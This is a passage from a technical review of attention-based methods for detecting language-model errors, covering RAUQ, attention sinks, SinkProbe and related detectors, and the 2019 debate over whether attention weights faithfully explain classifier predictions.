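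On TruthfulQA, 19 of the 20 answers that RAUQ rated most uncertain were false, but so were half of the 20 it rated least uncertain, mostly because of the common misbeliefs already mentioned. Models tend to repeat these misbeliefs with little uncertainty, as they do when learned associations lead to confident errors.

### How much attention contributes

Because RAUQ combines attention with token probabilities, its overall score doesn't show how much the attention weights add. These are the average PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B over the twelve datasets:

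| Detector | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score, original version | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens and selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ with attention removed | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ with recursion removed | 0.388 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Selecting heads and leaving out the prompt doubled the Attention Score's PRR, but attention alone was still a weak predictor. On TruthfulQA, the source of the falcon question, the version with selected heads scored −0.025, no better than chance.

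The Attention Score may also have performed poorly partly because Vazhentsev and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence, the reverse of how LLM-Check uses it. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* also treats it as a measure of confidence, and adds up the logarithms without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer texts tend to look more uncertain. Reversing the sign would not make the score useful in general, since its AUROC on questions with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.497, about chance, but it could change the results for individual datasets.

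RAUQ's PRR was 0.413, which is 0.043 higher than that of perplexity, a measure with no attention term. Removing attention from RAUQ lowered its PRR further, to 0.330, but perplexity is the fairer comparison. The researchers removed attention by setting every $a_i$ to 1, so 80 per cent of each token's confidence came from the tokens before it. This is a poor way to use the probabilities, and this version of RAUQ did worse than perplexity.

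More than half of this gain comes from one dataset, the science questions in SciQ, where RAUQ scored 0.506 and perplexity 0.244. Without SciQ, the average gain is about 0.02. The gain is also in some doubt because RAUQ's PRR on the CNN/DailyMail news summaries is 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in two side comparisons with the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Using either lower score would reduce RAUQ's twelve-dataset average by more than 0.02.

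Part of the gain may come from answer length. If the attention weights are small, then $c_i$ is close to $\alpha p_i$ for every token after the first, and the score for a layer is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i + \frac{N-1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity. The second depends only on the length of the answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.80 for two tokens and 1.45 for ten. Larger weights weaken this length effect, but it disappears only when every weight is 1. The test that removed attention therefore removed the length effect too.

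The SciQ results are consistent with a length effect. The probability of the whole answer, which is the same measure as perplexity but without the length adjustment, scored 0.459 on SciQ, compared with 0.244 for perplexity. RAUQ with attention removed scored 0.273. When Vazhentsev and colleagues instead subtracted the head's running average from each attention weight, the score stayed at 0.47 to 0.48. This subtraction brings the attention term close to zero on average but keeps the length effect. Length is a less likely explanation for the translation results, where RAUQ beat both perplexity and whole-answer probability by about 0.05 on each dataset.

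A direct test would replace every weight with the same constant, such as the selected head's usual value, but the paper doesn't include one. Hajji and colleagues' variant that averages attention over all earlier tokens comes close to this test, and it did as well as the original on their self-contradictory passages.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with a gradient measure, which estimates how much parts of the attention block contribute to the output. On seven datasets, the average PRR fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. They conclude that RAUQ could work with models that have no ordinary attention. The result also makes RAUQ's performance weak evidence that attention weights are special. Both measures may detect the same change inside the model, or the formula may work with almost any moderate numbers in place of the attention weights.

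For instruction-tuned models, attention has even less influence. Here RAUQ replaces each token's probability with a confidence measure based on next-token entropy and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9, so only a tenth of the weight goes to the term that contains attention. Across two such models, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for average next-token entropy alone. It did better in five of the six combinations of model and task, so the improvement is probably real, but nearly all of the detector's performance comes from predictive uncertainty, which can be measured without attention.

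### Other reasons for a drop

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that when a model makes something up, it relies on general expectations about the topic or about what usually comes next, so its attention shifts away from the immediate context. They didn't test this by changing the attention or the model's knowledge.

The same drop could occur before a correct answer. A position's own token is already in its running total, so a head there has to attend elsewhere to bring in new information. If recall works as Geva and colleagues found, some heads should attend to "Obama" just before the model produces "Honolulu", which may well leave less attention for the newest token. A stronger attention sink would have the same effect. In these cases the drop would mean that the model is retrieving information, or that its heads have nothing in particular to attend to, whether or not the next word is right.

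The kind of word that comes next could also matter. The first piece of a name, a number or a rare word is hard to predict from the word just before it, so a head may attend further back even when the model's answer is correct. The paper's examples don't separate this effect from the effect of error. The wrong tokens include "falcon", "Japan" as the origin of fortune cookies, "Mozart" as the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and, in summaries, an invented prison term, price and age. Each is the most informative word in its sentence, while many of the correct tokens around it are routine grammar or repeat the question. Attention to the preceding token might therefore have dropped just as sharply if the model had written "dagger" instead of "falcon".

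Comparing whole answers helps only partly. On TruthfulQA, the selected head's average attention to the preceding token was clearly higher in correct answers than in incorrect ones, though averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid the difference. But the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies its premise. For example, the correct answer to a question about where to see real ghosts is that there are no such places, while an incorrect answer names a cemetery. Correct answers may therefore contain fewer names and other specific words.

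Other datasets suggest that word type is not the whole explanation. Nearly all trivia answers are names or short phrases, whether right or wrong, but attention alone, with selected heads, still had a PRR of 0.151 on them. On MMLU, where the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, the PRR was 0.414. Names and rare words can't explain that result, though a habit of choosing one letter when unsure might.

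In the same paper, RAUQ worked better with the attention weight itself than with a measure of how far the weight falls below the head's usual level. The original had an average PRR of 0.413, while versions that subtracted a running average had 0.361 and 0.366. Much of that gap comes from the inconsistent news-summary dataset, but without that dataset the original still scores higher, at 0.41 against 0.38 and 0.39. These results cast some doubt on the idea that the drop itself is the signal, because measuring the drop should then work at least as well as using the weight. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that the absolute weight is already a strong indicator. A sharper test of whether it indicates error would compare right and wrong answers at the same point in the same sentence, for example just after "was born in" for many different people.

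## Attention sinks and the error signals built on them

When a head attends less to the newest token, the lost attention often goes to an attention sink, usually the start token. Sinks absorb so much attention in most language models that they affect nearly every attention-based detector. One recent detector, SinkProbe, uses sink strength as its only signal. However, trained models form sinks on almost any input, mainly for reasons that have little to do with whether they can answer correctly.

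### How researchers found sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to make models handle endless text, such as a very long chat. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits memory use, but when Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity was 5,158 (lower is better). Perplexity was 5.40 when the researchers kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

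The opening tokens of a book barely help predict a much later page, so their content probably wasn't what mattered. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the four tokens with line breaks, which gave a perplexity of 5.60.

Deleting a sink does so much damage because it changes every other attention weight. In the last row of the four-token example, the start token gets half the attention. Without it, the other three weights would double, and the head would pass on twice as much content from those tokens as it did in training.

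Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the pattern back to papers from 2019 that called it "null attention" or a "no-op". It has since become a research field of its own. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review over 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and stress that a sink must also carry little information, in addition to receiving high attention. A name that receives most of a head's attention because the model needs it is therefore not a sink.

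### Why attention collects on an uninformative token

Many attention heads are useful at only a few positions. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when there is no apostrophe, its attention has to go somewhere harmless.

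Attention to the start token has little effect on the head's output because the token's value vector is short. In this head it was the shortest in the text, and the apostrophe's was the longest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value vectors in the four-token example have a length of 0.1 for the start token and 3 for "Obama". In the last row, the start token contributes a vector of length 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and "Obama" contributes one of length 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. The contribution from "Obama" is six times as long, even though "Obama" gets a fifth as much attention. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the start token therefore adds almost nothing to the running total.

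Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the same short value vectors in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's key was also short, which should lower its attention scores. But the key pointed in a similar direction to later tokens' queries, which was enough to make the scores high.

Ran-Milo proved that the sum-to-1 rule forces sinks in a task where a head must act when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. To get close to zero error on this task, a single-layer softmax model must put nearly all of its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. This fits with experiments by Gu and colleagues, who trained language models of up to a billion parameters using a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 and found no sinks.

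The training objective also affects how much attention sinks receive. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained tiny models, with about a million parameters, to find a value hidden in filler text. Models that also had to predict the next token at every position gave 31.6 per cent of their attention to the first token, compared with 4.9 per cent for models of the same design that had to predict only the final answer. Both kinds found the right value about a third of the time. This fits the idea that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read.

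In a trial run, Rizwan and colleagues also made the filler harder to predict by randomising half of its tokens instead of 15 per cent. The first token's share of attention rose from 9.5 to 43.8 per cent. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single run that they used only to choose their settings. If the result replicates, it would suggest that sinks grow with uncertainty caused by randomness in the text, rather than by missing knowledge.

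Sinks form differently in different models. In GPT-2, the sink depends on position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, erased the first token's identity, and the sink kept 99.7 per cent of its strength. When they instead gave the first position the position signal of the second, the sink kept only 3 per cent. They traced the sink to three interacting parts of the model, but other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these parts. A given amount of attention on the first token may therefore mean different things in different model families.

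### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the model as a whole by limiting how much token vectors mix. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens at every layer, and in a deep model too much mixing would make them so alike that the model could hardly distinguish the tokens. A head that attends to a sink mixes in almost nothing.

To test this, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much more when they removed the start token.

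Their theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the start token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 73 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter one. The researchers also trained small models that differed only in the length of their training texts. Those trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the texts got longer.

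These results support the theory, but they would also make sense if sinks were only a by-product of idle heads. A larger model may have more specialised heads, which are idle most of the time. The two accounts are compatible, since an idle head reduces mixing.

Models can come to depend heavily on one sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with 120 million parameters on texts that always began with the start token, then tested it without that token. The share of heads with a sink, meaning an average weight above 0.3 on the first position, fell from 91 per cent to almost zero. The model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900). Another model, trained without a fixed start token, formed a sink on whichever token came first, and adding a start token made almost no difference to its loss. The first model's collapse therefore shows dependence on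 a familiar token, but it is a poor measure of what sinks do in general, because that model had never seen an input without the start token.

### Models with weaker sinks

If heads use sinks to avoid adding anything, a more direct way to switch them off should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

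$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised running total at the current position, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ keeps each entry of the gate between 0 and 1. When all the entries are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing at that position, regardless of where it attends.

In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. The model also predicted text slightly better. Other versions of the gate show which feature matters:

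| Gate on the head's output | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, depends on the position | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Same setting for every input | 36.4% |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head can turn off its own output at particular positions. This is some of the best evidence that sinks mainly absorb attention from idle heads.

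A gate helps only if the model learns to close it. When Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to their tiny models, the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, a small change given that their ungated runs ranged from 9 to 46 per cent. Their gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

Another approach is to give the model a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters and put the same learned token at the start of every training text. For long texts, it then needed to keep only that one token and the most recent ones, whereas an ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens to do nearly as well. They also tested a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

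$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}.$$

This works like adding a token whose key and value are zero. When the other tokens' scores are all very low, their weights can sum to almost zero. In practice, the model still relied partly on its initial tokens.

In a gated model, the gate values show which heads are idle, and an error detector that reads only attention weights would miss this. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a recent model with a million-token context window. Only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention, all with gates. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of computing softmax weights over them. Sinks still occur in new models, though. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to design the software in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* around early blocks of text that nearly every position selects.

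### What an idle head can mean

The apostrophe head in Gemma is idle after "born in" whether the model is about to write "Honolulu" or "Chicago". Its attention to the start token shows only that the previous token was not an apostrophe. In many other heads with narrow functions, attention to the start token presumably shows only that the input they respond to is absent.

A strong sink could be more informative in a head that extracts facts about people. Ferrando and colleagues found that making a model treat a name as unfamiliar reduced the attention that such heads gave to the name. The lost attention probably goes to the start token. But the same head would also be idle during a chemistry question that the model can answer. Linking its idleness to missing knowledge would require comparing questions that all depend on facts about people.

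The overall amount of attention on sinks is even less informative. Gu and colleagues fed models random sequences of tokens, which have no meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, 90 per cent of heads still had a sink on the first token, compared with 92 per cent for ordinary text. When the input was one token repeated many times, the share fell to zero, because the model treats identical tokens identically and so spreads attention over all of them.

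### SinkProbe

SinkProbe therefore looks at individual heads. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduced the method, which has nothing to do with a set of tests that Rizwan and colleagues gave the same name. It starts from the sink score, the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later positions in a text of $T$ tokens:

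$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{u,i}.$$

This is Gu and colleagues' definition. The SinkProbe paper prints $T-i$ in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero for the last token.

A token's score is the average of its column in the attention table, leaving out positions hidden by the causal mask. In the four-token example, the start token's column contains 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so its score is 2.8/4, or 0.70. "Obama" has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.23. "Born" has 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 0.15. "In" has a single entry, so its score is 0.2.

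For each head, SinkProbe sorts these scores and keeps the $k$ largest. With $k=2$, the example head contributes 0.70 and 0.23. The method discards the tokens' identities and positions, joins the numbers from all heads into one list and passes it to a logistic regression. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so $k=10$ gives 6,720 numbers per answer.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets. Five contained factual or reading questions and two contained mathematical problems. GPT-4.1 compared most answers with a reference answer, and a program checked one of the mathematical sets, so the labels mostly record factual errors and wrong calculations. SinkProbe's AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.90. These are the results for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo:

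| Dataset | SinkProbe | Lookback ratio | Topological | Laplacian | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| UMWP | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

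All but the Attention Score are trained probes. SinkProbe had the best score in 23 of the 28 pairings of model and dataset, but in 20 of those it beat the next-best method by 1.4 per cent or less. Its largest gain was 4.9 per cent, and its five losses ranged from 0.2 to 6.4 per cent.

Part of this lead may come from how the researchers chose $k$. They tried nine values and reported the best one for each model and dataset. The Laplacian method had the same advantage, but the lookback ratio has no such setting. When margins are around 1 per cent, reporting the best of several attempts can change which method comes first.

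The choice of $k$ also affects what the probe detects. The SinkProbe paper finds that small values of $k$ work almost as well as large ones, and concludes that a few dominant sinks carry most of the signal. But the best value was 50 or 100 in 22 of the 28 pairings. For a short question and answer, the top 100 scores may cover most of the text, including many tokens that would not ordinarily be called sinks.

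Some high-ranking tokens may not be sinks. The top-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt, and was typically the start token, but lower-ranked tokens came increasingly from the answer. Late tokens are more likely to get extreme scores because their scores average over very few positions. In the example, "in" outranks "born" because its score is a single weight, its attention to itself. SinkProbe may therefore pick up some of the same signal as detectors based on attention to the newest token.

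### How other detectors relate to sink scores

The SinkProbe paper argues that several older detectors depend on sinks without their inventors having realised it. For one of them the link is exact. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* treats a head's attention table as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strength of the links between them. It then computes the Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to study how well a graph is connected:

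$$L = D - A.$$

$A$ is the attention table. $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each token's sink score, which is the average attention it receives. The detector uses the largest eigenvalues of $L$ in each head.

Like the attention table, $L$ is triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, so the determinant of $L-\lambda I$ is the product of its diagonal entries:

$$\det(L-\lambda I) = \prod_i (L_{ii}-\lambda).$$

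The eigenvalues are the values of $\lambda$ that make this zero, which are the diagonal entries themselves:

$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{i,i}.$$

Each eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. In the example:

| Token | Sink score | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Obama | 0.23 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| born | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
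| in | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

The subtraction reverses much of the ranking. "Born" has the lowest sink score but the highest eigenvalue, and the start token goes from first to last. The start token's self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue is never positive. Because the Laplacian detector keeps the largest eigenvalues, it tends to leave out the start token, which is the model's strongest sink and the first one SinkProbe records. The two methods therefore draw on different tokens, even though an exact formula links them.

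The formula also weakens the original motivation for the Laplacian, which was that errors might come from bottlenecks in the flow of information. The eigenvalues of some graphs can reveal such bottlenecks, but here the eigenvalues depend only on column averages and self-attention. They would be the same if a token received the same amount of attention from different later tokens, so they cannot trace the path that information takes.

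Because the attention table is triangular, its eigenvalues are the self-attention weights. The Attention Score is exactly the average of their logarithms, which links it to self-attention rather than to sinks. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the self-attention weights scored 0.84 and one on the Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.89, so the attention that tokens receive from later positions seems to add information.

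Strong sinks usually lower the Attention Score, because a position that gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink has at most 0.1 left for itself. But sink scores can also change while the Attention Score stays the same. For example, moving the last row's 0.5 from the start token to "Obama" would lower the start token's sink score from 0.70 to 0.58 and raise that of "Obama" from 0.23 to 0.40, without changing the Attention Score. Sriramanan and colleagues found higher Attention Scores for false text, which is the opposite of what we would expect if errors came with stronger sinks.

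The lookback ratio is even less closely connected to attention sinks. It compares groups of weights within a row of the attention matrix, whereas a sink score averages down a column. A sink in the prompt raises the ratio because its weight counts as attention to the context, and a sink in the generated text lowers it. A high ratio can therefore come from a head that attends heavily to the source text or from an inactive head that puts most of its weight on the start token.

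TOHA, the topological detector in the results table, converts each attention weight $a$ into a distance of $1-a$. It merges the prompt into a single point and finds the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every generated token to that point, directly or through other generated tokens. In the example, the prompt is the start token and "Obama". The strongest link from "born" to the prompt has a weight of 0.6, or a distance of 0.4, and the strongest link from "in" to the prompt has a distance of 0.5. The distance between "in" and "born" is 0.8, so TOHA uses the two direct links to the prompt, for a total of 0.9. Both lead to the start token, so the attention to "Obama" doesn't affect the result. A strong sink will often dominate the measure in this way, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

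### How closely sinks are tied to errors

In its abstract, SinkProbe describes hallucinations as deeply entangled with attention sinks, but its conclusion more cautiously calls sink scores a correlational signal. The experiments support only a correlation, because the researchers did not change any sinks to see whether the answers changed.

The results also do not show that stronger sinks generally accompany errors. As with Lookback Lens, the coefficients can have either sign, so a strong sink in one head may raise the predicted likelihood of an error, while a strong sink in another lowers it. When the researchers forced the probe to use as few scores as possible, it kept only 1 to 4 per cent of them. The signal may be less localised than this suggests, because a probe of this kind often keeps one of several overlapping scores and drops the rest.

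As a possible mechanism, the paper suggests that the informative sinks are those with long value vectors, which can strongly affect a head's output. To support this, it compares the lengths of attention outputs for right and wrong answers in Llama-3.2-3B. On two datasets, the difference peaked in the middle layers, which also gave the probe its most useful scores. This is suggestive, but the two peaks could have unrelated causes, and the pattern did not hold in every layer.

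The suggestion also fits poorly with the usual meaning of a sink, because a head is not idle if a token receives a lot of its attention and passes on a lot of content. Most of the top-ranked tokens were special tokens, spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format. Some researchers think models use such tokens to store information for later, which could explain long value vectors. In that case, SinkProbe would partly measure how the model gathers information, and the finding that idle heads attend to the start token would not explain SinkProbe's success.

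The researchers also removed answers that were too long or that GPT-4.1 could not verify, for example because they contained no explicit answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEvalQA, this removed about a quarter of the answers. If many of these were refusals or hedged replies, the tests left out some of the cases that matter most for uncertainty, where the reply itself indicated that the model lacked the answer.

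The biggest gap is that the main results compare the method only with others that use attention, and the appendices add no detector based on token probabilities or answer length. Length is a concern because a longer text divides attention among more tokens. In Rizwan and colleagues' ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6 per cent at 96 tokens to 12.6 per cent at 768, even though it rose from about 30 to 97 times what an equal split would give. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe could identify them by length alone. Comparing against token probabilities is just as important, because in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests the probability of the answer usually predicted errors at least as well as attention did.

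## The experiments on whether attention explains a prediction

SinkProbe and the other detectors only have to predict which answers are wrong, but people who highlight the words with the largest attention weights usually mean that the model gave its answer because of those words. Researchers tested this idea in 2019 on text classifiers much smaller and simpler than today's language models. The resulting debate continues, partly because participants want different things from an explanation.

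### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how faithful an explanation is to the model's reasoning from how plausible it seems to people. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and a heatmap highlights "waste of time". Most readers will find that convincing. But if the classifier relied on "minutes", which happened to be common in the negative reviews it was trained on, the heatmap is unfaithful. Highlighting "minutes" would be faithful, though it would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

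Researchers can test plausibility by asking people. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which judges assessed whether the three most-attended words in each of 200 texts were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which Bibal and colleagues take as a sign that such words can form a plausible explanation. But agreement alone doesn't show that the judges found the words relevant, and even if they all did, that would not make the explanation faithful.

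Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can look up a model's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. Importance scores must predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing a word, and the model's training must have covered the altered states it creates. Much of the 2019 debate was about the second condition, although nobody had yet stated it that way.

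### Three experiments on recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM. This is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ it produces for each word also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and for a yes-or-no task the model predicts

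$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector. Each word has just one attention weight, so there is no need to choose between heads or layers.

The researchers trained these models on seven yes-or-no tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts and finding diabetes in hospital records. They also trained them on questions about CNN news articles, on three sets of artificial stories called bAbI, and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

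In the first experiment, they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in output after deleting the word. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

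Four words form six pairs. If the rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is 2/6, or 0.33, which is close to many of the averages the researchers found. The ranges below cover the different classes that the model could predict:

| Task | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
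| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| CNN questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |

The last column comes from a model with the same kind of attention but no recurrent network, so each word's vector contains information about that word alone. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in this model. Much of the disagreement in the recurrent models is therefore probably because attention weighs vectors that already mix several words, while the gradient measures the effect of each original word.

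In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words in the record probably indicated the diagnosis, and the prediction changed a great deal when those words lost their attention weight.

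In the third experiment, the researchers searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. On the classification tasks, they let the output move by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time with natural logarithms, so the maximum is about 0.69 instead of 1. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

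The formula for $\hat y$ shows how this can happen. The product $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the score the text would get if word $t$ had all the attention, and the actual score is the average of these products, weighted by attention. As an invented example, suppose the scores are −6 for "waste", −4.6 for "was" and −3.2 for "movie". Splitting the attention evenly between "waste" and "movie" gives −4.6, and so does putting all of it on "was". Both sets of weights give an output of 0.01, but they attend to entirely different words, so their divergence is the maximum, 0.69. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only the output has to stay the same.

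Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found.

### Removing what the model attends to most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. To test a vector's importance, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

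The models in the main results attended to whole sentences in the final layer. On about 8 to 12 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the most-attended sentence changed the model's decision while removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened on only 1 to 3 per cent. The largest weight was therefore informative, but removing the most-attended sentence still left the decision unchanged on roughly 86 to 91 per cent of texts. Redundancy is a likely reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough.

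Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, from the largest attention weight down, until the decision changed, and repeated this with the vectors ordered by gradient. The better ranking is the one that changes the decision after fewer removals. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, which mixes neighbouring words or the whole text before attention, the gradient order was better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation with gradients, because both rankings are compared by their effect on the output, without presuming either is correct.

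Without an encoder, the models changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. These results match the last column of the correlation table. Attention seems to be a reasonable guide to importance when each vector stands for one word, but a poor one when a recurrent network has spread the relevant information across the text.

### Four tests in reply

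Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent classifier on six of the yes-or-no datasets.

They first checked whether the models needed attention at all, by training versions in which every word always had the same weight. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the positive cases without raising false alarms:

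| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention made almost no difference on the last two datasets. If a model does nearly as well without learning attention weights, shuffling them should have little effect, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from the later tests. They kept SST as a borderline case.

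The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. The researchers trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and compared the weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but they varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such patients less impressive.

For the third test, they froze the recurrent model's attention weights and gave them to a simpler classifier that looks at each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The table compares them with equal weights, with weights the simple classifier learned for itself, and with weights from the deliberately different models of the fourth test:

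| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the second model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights contain useful information about the task. This doesn't establish that they are faithful, because the test measures how well the second model can use them, not how the recurrent model used them. The weights could also help because their pattern partly reveals the recurrent model's prediction, since that model had read the whole text before assigning them.

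In the fourth test, the researchers trained whole new models to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. For each text, the training loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

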